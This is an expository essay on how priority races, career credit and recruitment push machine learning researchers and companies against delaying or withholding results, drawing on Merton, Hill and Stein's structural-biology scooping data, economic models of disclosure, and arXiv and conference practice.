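# Priority, career credit and recruitment as pressures against withholding machine learning research

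## How machine learning research earns credit and what withholding gives up

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data, earn their reputations much as other scientists do, by publishing new results before anyone else. Priority is recognition as the first to report a result, and a team is scooped when another team reports the same or a very similar result before it does. Withholding a finished result means delaying its release, leaving parts out or never releasing it. Universities and companies treat a record of new results as evidence of ability when they hire and promote, as do some immigration authorities when they assess applicants, so withholding puts a researcher at a disadvantage.

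Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, described a community that shares its findings publicly and often puts complete source code online. Researchers still have reasons to withhold a result. Hagendorff pointed to programs that generate convincing text or video, find weaknesses in software or guess a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, and asked whether the reputation gained by publishing such work is worth the risk that others will weaponise it. Companies also have a commercial reason, since competitors can use a published method. And researchers with a finished result may wait to publish it until they have run more checks or taken the next step in the project.

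### Priority as the reward for disclosure

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), gives the classic account of why scientists publish. Merton listed four norms that scientists hold to be binding. One of them, which he called "communism", is that findings belong to the scientific community. The discoverer has no right to control how a finding is used, only a claim to recognition and esteem roughly in proportion to what it adds. Merton wrote that this recognition is "contingent upon publication". It is also the only property a scientist can have in a discovery, and he thought this explained the bitter disputes over who came first that recur throughout the history of science.

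Merton's example of withholding was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who kept important discoveries to himself. Other scientists admired his talent but disapproved of his silence, and Merton added that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. Merton was writing about misplaced modesty, though, and did not discuss there how the norm should apply to a discovery that others could use to do harm.

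Scientists' practice is looser than their norms. Ian Mitroff proposed a set of counter-norms to Merton's, and the list of them in *Where telescopes cannot (yet) see* (2017) includes "protective control over results". Still, Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites two surveys in which more than 90 percent of scientists recognised the norm of sharing, and adds that most scientists consistently follow it, though perhaps not as many as recognise it.

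*On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) offers an economic explanation of why science rewards priority. Nobody outside the laboratory can monitor a scientist's effort or intentions, so a reward for either would go to anyone who claimed to have worked hard or meant well. Other scientists can examine a success once it is disclosed, so a reward can depend on that. The winner takes most of the prize because a team that announces second could have copied the first and then sworn that it worked alone. Few people could live on such prizes, so universities pay a fixed wage, usually for teaching, and add promotions and honours for priority. Under this arrangement, which Barba Navaretti and colleagues call a remarkable social innovation, scientists acquire a private asset by giving their knowledge away.

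Their argument implies, though they do not say so, that a hiring committee that cannot reward effort or intention cannot reward restraint either. One researcher may keep a method secret because criminals could use it, another because an employer wants to sell it, and a third because the proofs need another month. Until they publish, all three have the same gap in their publication lists and lose the same career credit. This inference about how hiring works is not based on measurements, and it has exceptions. Barba Navaretti and colleagues concede that people hear about unpublished work when the researchers doing it already have a strong record, which suggests that a well-known professor loses less by withholding than a doctoral student does. An employer who can inspect the secret work may also pay for it directly.

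Heesen describes credit as a stock that scientists accumulate and use to advance, affecting both their income and their standing. The economist Ryan Hill described it to Kellogg Insight (2025), his business school's magazine, as "credit that I can turn into salary from a university". Under what Heesen calls the priority rule, the first scientist to publish gets all the credit, however small the gap. This is a simplification, because scooped teams still get some credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scooped teams in structural biology received 21 percent fewer citations.

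Scientists risk being beaten to a discovery because few discoveries depend on one person. Merton argued in 1961, in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning that several people would have made them independently. But this risk can also make scientists secretive. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose view Heesen disputes, holds that priority gives a scientist every reason to publish a discovery as soon as it is complete, but also to hide data and half-formed ideas before that, since a rival could use them to finish first.

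### The path of a machine learning paper

Researchers in most sciences aim to publish in journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. These conferences review full papers and, according to Sutton and Gong (2017), typically accept between 10 and 30 percent of them. The main general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also submit to ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Journals review papers all year round but are a secondary route to publication. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers would appear at its 2026 meeting, compared with thousands of papers in its main programme.

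A typical paper begins with an idea and a set of experiments, which may take a few weeks or more than a year. Once the authors have written up the result, they decide whether to post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Machine learning preprints usually go on arXiv, a free online archive. The posting carries a date and the authors' names, so it can establish priority months before any reviewer reaches a verdict. Conference review is usually anonymous, which fits a little awkwardly with named preprints. The NeurIPS 2026 paper template has one setting that produces a named version for arXiv and a default setting that removes the names from the copy for reviewers.

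The practice of posting papers before acceptance varies by community. Sutton and Gong matched papers accepted at leading conferences against arXiv and found that 48 percent of ICML's 2017 papers had gone online before acceptance, compared with 9 percent of ACL's. These figures are nine years old and exclude rejected papers, but they show that posting early was already common in machine learning when it was still rare in computational linguistics.

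Authors had to send full papers to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 and were due to hear the decision twenty weeks later, on 24 September. The conference is in December, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52 percent. After a rejection, authors commonly revise the paper and submit it to the next conference, waiting several months each time. Sutton and Gong call this cycle "conference ping-pong". A preprint lets other people read and use the work in the meantime. ICLR has made submissions and their reviews public, including those it rejected, so an author who submits there discloses the research whether or not the paper is accepted.

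A preprint can earn citations before the paper is formally presented. Sutton and Gong observed that in fast-moving areas, a conference may present an influential paper and follow-on work in the same session, because the second team had read the preprint. *Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015), a study of what online attention to research means, links citations to Merton's theory, in which authors cite colleagues to acknowledge an intellectual debt and citations are rewards for scientific work. Other sociologists doubt that authors cite so fairly, but this hardly matters for a career, because committees can count citations without knowing why authors made them.

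A published conference paper becomes a line on a CV, with a title, a list of authors and the name of the conference. A reader who knows nothing about the topic can still tell from "NeurIPS" that the paper passed peer review that rejects three in four submissions. This makes the line useful to busy employers, and it explains why an unpublished result, however good, is worth so little to anyone applying for a job.

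### What delay, partial disclosure and permanent withholding cost

**Delay** still allows a team to earn the full reward, but another team may report the result first, and that risk is greater the more crowded the topic. Suppose a team finished a paper in late April 2026 and held it for six months. It would miss the May deadline for NeurIPS, but in late October it could still post a preprint, claim priority if nobody else had reported the result, and submit to the next conference. The lasting damage would fall on a member of the team who needed the paper for job applications that autumn. Some delays are the authors' own choice. Others are company policy, such as the embargo, a fixed waiting period before release, that Google DeepMind has reportedly placed on some of its papers.

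**Partial disclosure** means publishing a result while withholding some of what others would need to reproduce or use it. Hagendorff ranks the options from least to most disclosure: the idea alone, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. Researchers can therefore choose how cautious to be, since the less they share, the more skill an outsider needs to rebuild the system.

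Credit also comes in degrees, but it doesn't fall in proportion to how much a team withholds. A team that publishes a detailed paper but keeps the trained model to itself still gets a priority date, a conference paper and a CV line. It mainly loses citations from people who would have built on the model. OpenAI did roughly this in 2019, when it described its text generator GPT-2 in a paper and at first held back the full-size version. Publishing only the concept leaves a team with a weaker claim to credit, because reviewers have little to check and whoever works out the missing method can publish it and claim priority for that part.

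Publishing even a partial account can help a rival. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one. They kept the credit for the theory, but Heesen thinks they lost the race to build the first working device at least partly because their paper spurred other teams on.

**Permanent withholding** gives up all public credit for the result. The researchers have no paper to cite, no line on the CV and no dated record of the finding. If another team publishes the same result two years later, other scientists have no reason to believe that the first team had it earlier. Only colleagues and employers who know about the work privately can give the first team credit for it. The sacrifice is hardest to justify to oneself when rediscovery looks likely, because the result then becomes public anyway under someone else's name. Withholding can still be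 useful in such cases. If the result exposes a weakness in widely used software, for example, an extra year may be long enough to repair it.

### The pressures and the evidence about them

Fear of being scooped mostly affects when researchers publish. It is strongest when they believe others are close to the same result, and it makes even a short delay feel dangerous. The need for career credit does not depend on rivals, since a doctoral student with no competitors still needs papers to graduate and find work. Recruitment puts pressure on the employer. Scientists who want public credit may refuse to join a company that forbids them to publish, or may leave it, so a company that restricts publication has to accept a smaller pool of candidates or offer them something else, such as money. These pressures can conflict, as when a researcher accepts the loss of papers in exchange for a high enough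 salary.

Each kind of evidence on this subject has limits. Economic models can show when a researcher who cares only about credit would publish or wait, but not how many researchers are like that. The study of lost races in structural biology measures what researchers lose by coming second, but careers and publishing habits in that field differ from those in machine learning. Posting and review records show when authors hurry, but they include only papers that someone chose to submit or post. Hagendorff had this difficulty in mind when he remarked how little anyone can know about knowledge that is not public. Conference, university and immigration rules establish what counts officially, though officials and committees may weigh it differently in practice. Pay data can show how much salary scientists give up for the freedom to publish, provided that those who accept secrecy are otherwise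 similar to those who do not. Company policies, and staff movements after a policy changes, bear most closely on recruitment, but people leave jobs for many reasons at once. Surveys and individual cases are the only direct evidence of what researchers were thinking when they decided, and they depend on what those researchers remember and are willing to admit.

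## Economic models of the decision to publish or hold back

Economists often isolate the effect of credit by modeling a scientist who wants only credit and working out when that scientist would publish. Hill and Stein (2025) built such a model in *Race to the Bottom* to explain why competition to publish first might lower the quality of research.

### Quality against the risk of being scooped

In the model, two scientists work separately on the same project, and neither can see how far along the other is. Each scientist first decides how much to invest in getting started, for instance by writing a grant proposal or producing preliminary results. If the project gets going, she then decides how long to work on it before publishing, a time Hill and Stein call the maturation period. Working longer improves the paper, with diminishing returns, but gives the rival more time to finish first.

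Her expected reward is:

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

Here m is the maturation period and P is the project's potential, meaning how much acclaim it could bring. Q(m) is the share of that potential the researcher achieves by working for time m. π is the chance that she finishes first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the credit for first and second place. The first term reflects impatience, since recognition is worth less to her the later it comes. Hill and Stein assume only that second place earns less than first, so the loser may still earn some credit.

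A researcher should keep working on a paper as long as the gain in quality from another month outweighs the delay and the lower chance of coming first. She will therefore stop sooner if second place earns much less than first, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if she is likely to have a rival.

Doubling the potential P doubles the reward for every possible finishing date, so importance alone gives her no reason to hurry. It affects her timing through the earlier decision about investment. Both scientists invest more in starting a project with greater potential, so each is more likely to face a rival, and she hurries because of that competition. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush the most promising projects most and carry them out least well.

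When a researcher should publish depends heavily on the penalty for coming second. Suppose she is certain to have a rival, who is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before her to a year after, and ignore impatience. If coming second loses her 21 percent of the credit, the citation loss Hill and Stein measured in structural biology, the formula implies that she should publish once another month would improve the paper by less than about 1 percent. If she expects to lose 59 percent, the average guess of the structural biologists they surveyed, the threshold rises to about 3.5 percent.

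Hill and Stein tested their predictions on protein structures, because biologists can objectively measure how well a team has worked one out. They estimated each project's potential from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that care less about priority and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. After subtracting the pattern in those groups, they estimated that competition sped up high-potential projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

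That comparison also suggests that wanting credit can delay disclosure. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures in the public archive more than a year faster, on average, than other scientists. Hill and Stein think this is partly because these groups often don't write a paper, while other scientists usually wait until they have a draft ready to submit. So the scientists who hurried because of rivals were also holding back data until they could publish a paper based on it.

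In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to complete a hypothetical project. Those told a rival was unlikely answered 17 months on average, and those told one was likely answered 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would finish sooner with a rival, but the survey did not cover machine learning.

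Hill and Stein expect the full pattern in fields where researchers agree in advance on which projects matter, where losing a race carries a real penalty, and where quality depends more on steady effort than on lucky breakthroughs. Machine learning probably meets the first condition in areas where many teams compete on the same public benchmarks. The third is more doubtful, because an idea may work at the first attempt and extra months of work may add little.

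In this model, time spent on a project raises its quality, and quality earns credit. Waiting so that a company can repair its software benefits other people but earns the researcher no credit, so a scientist who cared only about credit would not delay publication for that reason.

### What a six-month delay costs

The simplest case is a team with a finished paper that would gain nothing from more work. Suppose rival teams publish the same result at an average rate of λ per month. The chance that at least one does so during a delay of T months is 1 − exp(−λT). With λ = 0.1, the average wait for a rival is ten months, and the chance of being scooped during a six-month delay is about 45 percent. Multiplying this chance by the measured 21 percent citation loss gives an expected loss of about 9 percent. Using the 59 percent loss that scientists predicted gives about 27 percent.

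The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, not an estimate for machine learning or any other field. The results for a six-month delay change a good deal with λ:

| Rival results per month (λ) | Chance of being scooped | Expected citation loss, using 21% | Expected citation loss, using 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 38% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 9% | 27% |
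| 0.3 | 83% | 18% | 49% |

The three lowest rates correspond roughly to figures from structural biology. In their study of lost races, Hill and Stein found that rivals scooped 3 percent of projects between submission and publication, or 8 percent among projects most like the one described in their survey. The scientists they surveyed estimated the risk at 27 percent. If that stage lasts about four months, these risks amount to about 0.008, 0.02 and 0.08 per month.

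A biologist considering a six-month delay would therefore expect to lose about 2 percent of citations based on the scoop rate for comparable projects and the measured citation penalty, but about 22 percent based on the survey respondents' beliefs. The respondents overestimated both the chance of being scooped and the penalty for it, and the two errors multiply. Machine learning researchers may judge these risks better or worse, but if they make similar mistakes, they will feel far more pressure against a short delay than the actual risk justifies.

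A team can also use the delay to improve its paper. At λ = 0.1, six months of extra work would have to raise the paper's citations by about a tenth to offset the measured penalty, and by more than a third to offset the penalty scientists expected.

The calculation treats a rival as equally likely to appear in any month, although machine learning papers tend to cluster around conference deadlines. The 9 percent loss is an average of two outcomes, since the team loses either nothing or about a fifth of its citations, and a doctoral student with only one paper may worry mostly about the second outcome. The 21 percent figure compares the loser of a race with its winner, rather than with what the loser would have earned without a rival. Hill and Stein found that the loser received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, and some of the winner's share might otherwise have gone to the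 loser.

Hill and Stein found that teams scooped at an earlier stage often widened their projects and used what the winner had published. Well-known laboratories also kept more of the credit when they were scooped. A model that assigns every team the same penalty for being scooped will therefore set it too high for some and too low for others.

### Why never publishing is different

In this example, the team's expected loss cannot exceed 21 percent however long it delays, because it eventually publishes and still gets 79 percent as many citations as the winner. That limit is too low for very long delays. The 21 percent figure comes from scooped teams that had already finished their work, and whose structures came out on average about four months after the winner's. A team that published three years after its rival would probably get much less than 79 percent of the winner's citations.

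A team that never publishes gets no public credit, even when λ is zero and there is no race to lose. Races can therefore explain why researchers resist a delay, but the career value of a paper is needed to explain why they resist never publishing.

The risk of being scooped during a delay and the lack of credit for permanently secret work call for different remedies. Hill and Stein note that some journals now consider scooped papers during a grace period. A machine learning conference could do the same, which would make a six-month delay less frightening. This would not help a researcher whose result must stay secret permanently, because there would be no paper to submit. An employer or university would have to give credit for the unpublished work.

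### Whether withholding is pointless if someone else will publish

One argument against withholding is that another team will publish the result soon anyway, so the first team would give up its credit for nothing. If rivals publish the same result at an average rate of λ per month, holding it for T months delays public knowledge of it by an average of (1 − exp(−λT)) / λ months. With λ = 0.1, a six-month hold delays it by about four and a half months, and never publishing delays it by ten. With λ = 0.3, or one rival every three or four months, the delays are only 2.8 and 3.3 months.

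Withholding a result can be worthwhile even if it delays publication by only three months. That may be long enough to repair a software flaw, but it helps much less if the result is a general method that criminals could use for decades and nobody is preparing a defence.

Withholding a result is a poor choice for a researcher in a crowded field. The expected citation loss per month of delay is λ, the monthly rate of being scooped, times the penalty for being scooped. With the measured penalty of 21 percent, the expected loss is about 0.4 percent of the paper's citations per month when λ is 0.02, and 6.3 percent when λ is 0.3. Researchers therefore lose least by delaying in quiet fields, where a delay also does the most to keep the result from the public.

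The argument also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two other teams would each publish at a rate of 0.05 per month, or 0.1 combined. If one of them also holds back, the average wait before the result is public rises from ten months to twenty. If all three teams publish because each expects the others to, their expectations cause the publication they predicted.

A researcher who wants to publish also has a motive to believe that rivals are close. The structural biologists estimated the chance of being scooped at more than three times the rate for comparable projects, even though the question was hypothetical and they had nothing to gain from the answer. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a dangerous result should therefore ask for evidence that a rival is close, such as recent preprints that lack only the last step.

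### Why companies allow publication and when they stop

A company has no academic career to advance, so it needs other reasons to let its scientists publish. One is recruitment, since the freedom to publish attracts scientists and may let the company pay them less. Another is access to outside research. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, cite earlier economists who saw publishing and conference attendance as a "ticket of admission" that helps companies absorb academic discoveries sooner. The main drawback is that competitors can read the papers too.

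Gans and colleagues model disclosure as a negotiation between a scientist, who wants to publish, and a company, which fears imitation. The two can keep the result secret, publish it, patent it, or both patent and publish it. A patent application has to disclose how the invention works, so a paper on the same invention reveals little more. If the patent also keeps imitators out, anything further the paper reveals does less harm. Gans and colleagues therefore conclude that stronger patent protection tends to make companies more open, a result they call counterintuitive.

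Gans and colleagues point out that companies most often allow publication in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. This pattern fits their conclusion, but recruitment alone would not explain it. If companies allowed publication only to save on salaries, publication might be most common where patents are weak. A method of training an AI system is harder to protect with a patent, because a competitor can use it inside its own data centre, where the patent holder is unlikely to find out. This suggests that AI companies have more reason for secrecy than drug companies once a method is worth copying, although Gans and colleagues did not study AI companies.

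Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, modelled what a company loses when its research helps competitors. The research makes the company's own products cheaper to develop, but some of the knowledge spills over and does the same for a rival's products. In the model, the company should invest in research until the saving on its own products no longer covers the cost of the research plus the profit it loses to the rival.

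They compared this with the records of 3,807 listed American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015, when American public companies published about 800,000 papers. They took a patent's citation of a company's paper as a sign that the inventor had used the research. Companies published more when their own patents had cited their earlier papers, and less when competitors' patents had. One citation from a competitor's patent was associated with a fall in the company's stock market value, and it took about 0.63 citations from the company's own patents to offset it.

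Arora and colleagues found that citations from competitors were associated with a lower company value, though they do not claim that the relationship is causal. They note that if companies published mainly to attract talented researchers or impress customers, these citations should raise a company's value by confirming that its science was good. Recruitment may still matter, but in these data its benefits did not outweigh the harm from competitors' use of the research.

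The model is of limited use for studying withholding because it assumes that some research always reaches competitors. The company chooses how much research to do, not whether to keep it secret. A company that publishes fewer papers may be doing less research, or it may be doing just as much and keeping it private, and a count of papers cannot distinguish the two. The published version, *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021), concludes that companies are likely to cut research's share of their research and development spending as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science. An AI company could restrict publication instead.

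Whether a lab gains financially from publishing can depend on how much profit its products make. Suppose that letting scientists publish saves a lab $2 million a year in salaries and recruitment costs, but the papers let competitors take 1 percent of the profit from its products. The lab gains from publishing as long as that profit is less than $200 million a year. A lab with no products can therefore promise scientists considerable freedom to publish at little cost. If its products later make $1 billion a year in profit, the same papers would cost it $10 million a year and still save only $2 million.

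The saving from letting researchers publish depends mostly on how many the lab employs, while the loss depends on its profits, which can grow much faster. A shortage of researchers could make publishing worthwhile again by making the freedom to publish more valuable in recruitment, although a company with large profits can offer money instead. The balance may also vary from paper to paper. Even a company that keeps its training methods secret loses little by publishing a theoretical result that no competitor can sell.

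Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined a related trade-off for large language models. A company that lets anyone download and modify its model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge for access straight away. Habibi found that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best open model on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

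Habibi's theory also predicts that the companies most likely to open their models own a substantial but not overwhelming share of the products that could use them. A small company has few products to improve and needs the revenue, while a company that owned nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders' help. These results concern releasing models, and a company can publish a paper about a model it keeps closed. But a paper that explains how to build a better model could also help competitors catch up, so a company with a large lead has a similar reason to hold the paper back.

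## What losing a publication race costs in structural biology

Hill and Stein measured the 21 percent citation loss in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To do so, they needed pairs of teams that had independently finished the same work. Such pairs are hard to find in most fields because two papers on one question may use different methods, and a team that loses a race may abandon its paper and leave no trace in publication records.

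### How the Protein Data Bank reveals races

Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Nearly all journals require a deposit before they publish a structure, so authors usually upload it around the time they submit the paper. The archive keeps the structure confidential, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. Hill and Stein could therefore see finished projects that were never published in a journal. The archive also groups proteins by the similarity of their amino acid sequences, so they could test objectively whether two teams had solved the same or nearly the same molecule.

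Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had both deposited versions of the same structure before either version became public. The team whose version was released first won, and the loser had finished its work without seeing the winner's. Hill and Stein left out races in which the releases came less than two weeks apart, because priority was unclear. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

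In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

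Comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the penalty if stronger teams usually won, because stronger teams' papers would attract more citations anyway. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university (28 percent, against 22 percent of losers), and Asian teams lost more often than they won. But winners' and losers' structures were almost equal in quality, and adjusting for the teams' locations, affiliations and past output reduced the estimated citation loss only from 24.5 to 20.8 percent. Hill and Stein calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least eight times as much as the measured ones to explain the results away. This evidence supports a causal claim much better than most data on scientific careers do, although it does not come from a randomised experiment.

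### What the losing team loses

Most teams that lost a race still published their projects, at a rate only 2.6 percentage points below the winners' 88 percent. Losing had a larger effect on a team's chance of publishing in one of the ten leading journals, which fell from 32 to about 26 percent. Winners received an average of 29 citations in the first five years, and losers received 21 percent fewer, counting unpublished projects as zero. Losers were also 24 percent less likely to produce a paper among that year's most-cited 10 percent.

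Journal editors and reviewers seem to cause most of the citation loss. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 percent once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Scooped papers occasionally reached *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90 percent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out. One publisher would share its editorial dates only anonymously, because it worried about public evidence that it published scooped papers.

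The loss also depended on how far behind the second team was. Teams whose structures came out within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost roughly half. Hill and Stein caution that teams partly choose how fast to respond, so the lag may not cause the whole difference.

Citations depended on a laboratory's reputation as well as on whether it won the race. Between evenly matched laboratories, the winner received about 55 percent of the two papers' combined citations. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65 percent, but when the lesser-known laboratory won, it received only 46 percent, less than its rival.

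In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams published about as many papers as those on winning teams, but received 20 percent fewer citations for them. (Hill and Stein's 2023 working paper had put this figure at 17 percent.) The gap was 34 percent for novices, who had been publishing for seven years or less, and 16 percent for veterans. Of the novices on winning teams, 47 percent published another paper in the life sciences within five years, compared with about 41 percent of those on losing teams. The effects were smaller and less certain after ten years. Losing a race may therefore affect a doctoral student's later career as well as the citations to that one paper.

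### What scientists believe they would lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and received 822 replies. They asked each respondent to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would publish it first. They also asked what would happen if the rival published first in *Science*. The table compares the average answers with the archive data, both for all projects and for those most similar to the imagined one. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.

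| | All projects | Projects like the imagined one | Scientists' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Fall in journal impact factor, in standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Citation loss relative to the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

The respondents were too pessimistic on every measure, but they had some reason to worry about journal placement. Among the most promising projects, papers that lost a race early in the submission process appeared in much lower-ranked journals, though they kept most of their citations.

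The survey may overstate how wrong scientists are. Only 9 percent of those contacted replied, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have counted papers that overlapped with theirs in ways the archive data do not show, which would raise their estimate of the risk.

Exaggerated fears of being scooped make scientists resist even a short delay. Experience may not correct these fears, because a team that always hurries never learns how little a delay would have hurt it. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said of the respondents, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." He and Stein hope that better information will ease these fears, but they did not test whether scientists who learned the real figures would wait longer.

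### How competition affects the quality of the work

Hill and Stein's companion study tested whether competition makes scientists rush. It used the archive's scores for technical quality, which include how detailed the X-ray data are and how well the proposed shape fits data the team set aside as a check.

Proteins with high potential were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner and to a lower standard. The quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, which suggests that it did not arise simply because careless researchers were drawn to important proteins.

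The structural-genomics groups had less to gain from publishing first, because their funders wanted them to map a wide range of protein shapes. Their work on low-potential proteins was similar in quality to that of other scientists. On high-potential proteins, they took slightly longer than usual while other scientists hurried, and their work was clearly better.

Quality also fell somewhat as potential rose in the structural-genomics groups. These groups may have felt some competition too, or important proteins may be harder to solve in ways the data do not capture. The timing results are less certain than the quality results because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing its protein crystals, which is often the slowest step.

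Other teams later deposited better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. The teams usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per structure, researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these repeat experiments since 1971.

The drop in planned checks in Hill and Stein's survey experiment was somewhat larger for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, steps that would have strengthened the scientists' own papers. Hill and Stein did not ask about reviews of how others might misuse a result, but competition probably reduces these at least as much, because they also take time and usually earn scientists less credit.

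### How far the results apply to machine learning

Hill and Stein chose structural biology because they knew of no other field whose records would allow the same kind of estimate. Machine learning preprints carry dates, but arXiv does not record papers that researchers finished and then abandoned, and no standard test shows that two papers report the same result. Applying the 21 percent figure to machine learning therefore requires considering how the fields differ.

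Preprints let a team learn sooner that it has lost a race. Four in five of the structural biologists surveyed said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication, so a rival's result often surprised a team that had already finished. A machine learning team is more likely to see a rival's preprint while its own experiments are still running, and can then change direction. Many biologists did so when a rival beat them before they had deposited their structures. Those biologists took 1.4 years longer over their projects than teams scooped after depositing, and still received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners.

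A machine learning team with a finished paper is better placed, because it can post a preprint within days of its rival's. If the pattern in structural biology holds, the team would lose few citations over such a short gap. A team that is deliberately withholding a paper can also keep the manuscript ready and post it once a rival has made the result public, when withholding it no longer protects anyone. The main danger is that readers will suspect the team of copying.

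A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it adds little. Hill and Stein suggest that this may make the penalty for being scooped higher in structural biology than in economics. Machine learning results usually overlap only partly. Two teams with the same basic idea may test it on different data or at different scales, which leaves the second team with something new to report. Each scoop may therefore do less harm, but partial scoops are probably more common. Mathematical proofs are closer to the protein case, because a second proof of a theorem needs a new method to attract much interest.

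Machine learning projects also tend to be shorter. Structural biologists typically took more than a year to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, whereas some machine learning experiments take weeks. A team that loses a race therefore wastes less work and can start another project sooner. But the same delay probably hurts the losing team more, because other researchers may already have built on the first paper by the time the second appears. In a busy area of machine learning, the citation loss that biologists suffered after an eight-month delay could follow a much shorter one.

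Because journal placement accounted for most of the loss in structural biology, the loss in machine learning depends heavily on how conference reviewers treat a scooped paper. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so the second team is not competing for one of a few places in *Science*. But if reviewers reject the paper as unoriginal, its result becomes more dated while the team waits for the next conference.

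Machine learning researchers who know a technique by the name one team gave it tend to cite that team's paper whenever they use it, and an equivalent method with another name may receive few citations. Most teams that come second would therefore lose little, because their papers would never have had many citations, but a team that narrowly missed naming a popular technique could lose nearly all the citations it would have received. The first team's name may not stick, since people may adopt a later version that has better code or comes from a more famous laboratory. A team that withholds a useful method gives its rivals time to attract users, and may not win them back by publishing later.

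## How priority is claimed through arXiv and conference deadlines

Machine learning has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, so teams usually establish priority by the date of their preprints. A team that finishes a month before its rival but posts its preprint a week after the rival does will appear to have come second.

### What an arXiv date shows

An author claims priority through arXiv by uploading a paper that names all its authors. Volunteer moderators check that it is suitable before arXiv posts it with its submission date and a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite. If the authors later revise the paper, arXiv keeps the old version and dates the new one separately. Anyone comparing two teams' claims can open the first version of each paper. If a team added its main result in the second version, only the second version's date supports its claim to that result.

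Physics Today (2026) reported that arXiv has about 300 moderators, and one former moderator, the astrophysicist Ralph Wijers, recalled spending about 30 seconds checking each paper. An arXiv date therefore shows that named people had made a claim public by a certain day, but not that the claim is right or that a team with a later date copied it.

A paper's arXiv posting date doesn't depend on the quality of the work, so authors have a reason to post before they finish checking it. Researchers call it "flag planting" when someone posts a thin early version mainly to claim an idea.

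*Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) covers 623 responses from researchers who work on language. Of the 134 who sometimes posted papers before acceptance, 80 percent said they wanted to publicise their research as soon as it was ready. Another common reason was to put a date on their ideas. Graduate students made up about a third of all respondents but two thirds of those who always posted their papers. This fits the idea that the people who most need credit are keenest to post, but the question also covered posting after acceptance, and students may have been more used to arXiv.

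### Deadlines and the rules on concurrent work

Conference deadlines lead many teams to release papers at about the same time. NeurIPS set its 2026 deadlines for 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. Rival teams aiming for the same conference plan to finish by the same deadline, and posting a finished manuscript on arXiv takes little extra work. Teams that started months apart can therefore release similar papers within days of each other.

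For a team holding back a finished paper, the risk of being scooped probably jumps around each big deadline. A six-week delay that includes a deadline should be riskier than one in a quiet part of the year.

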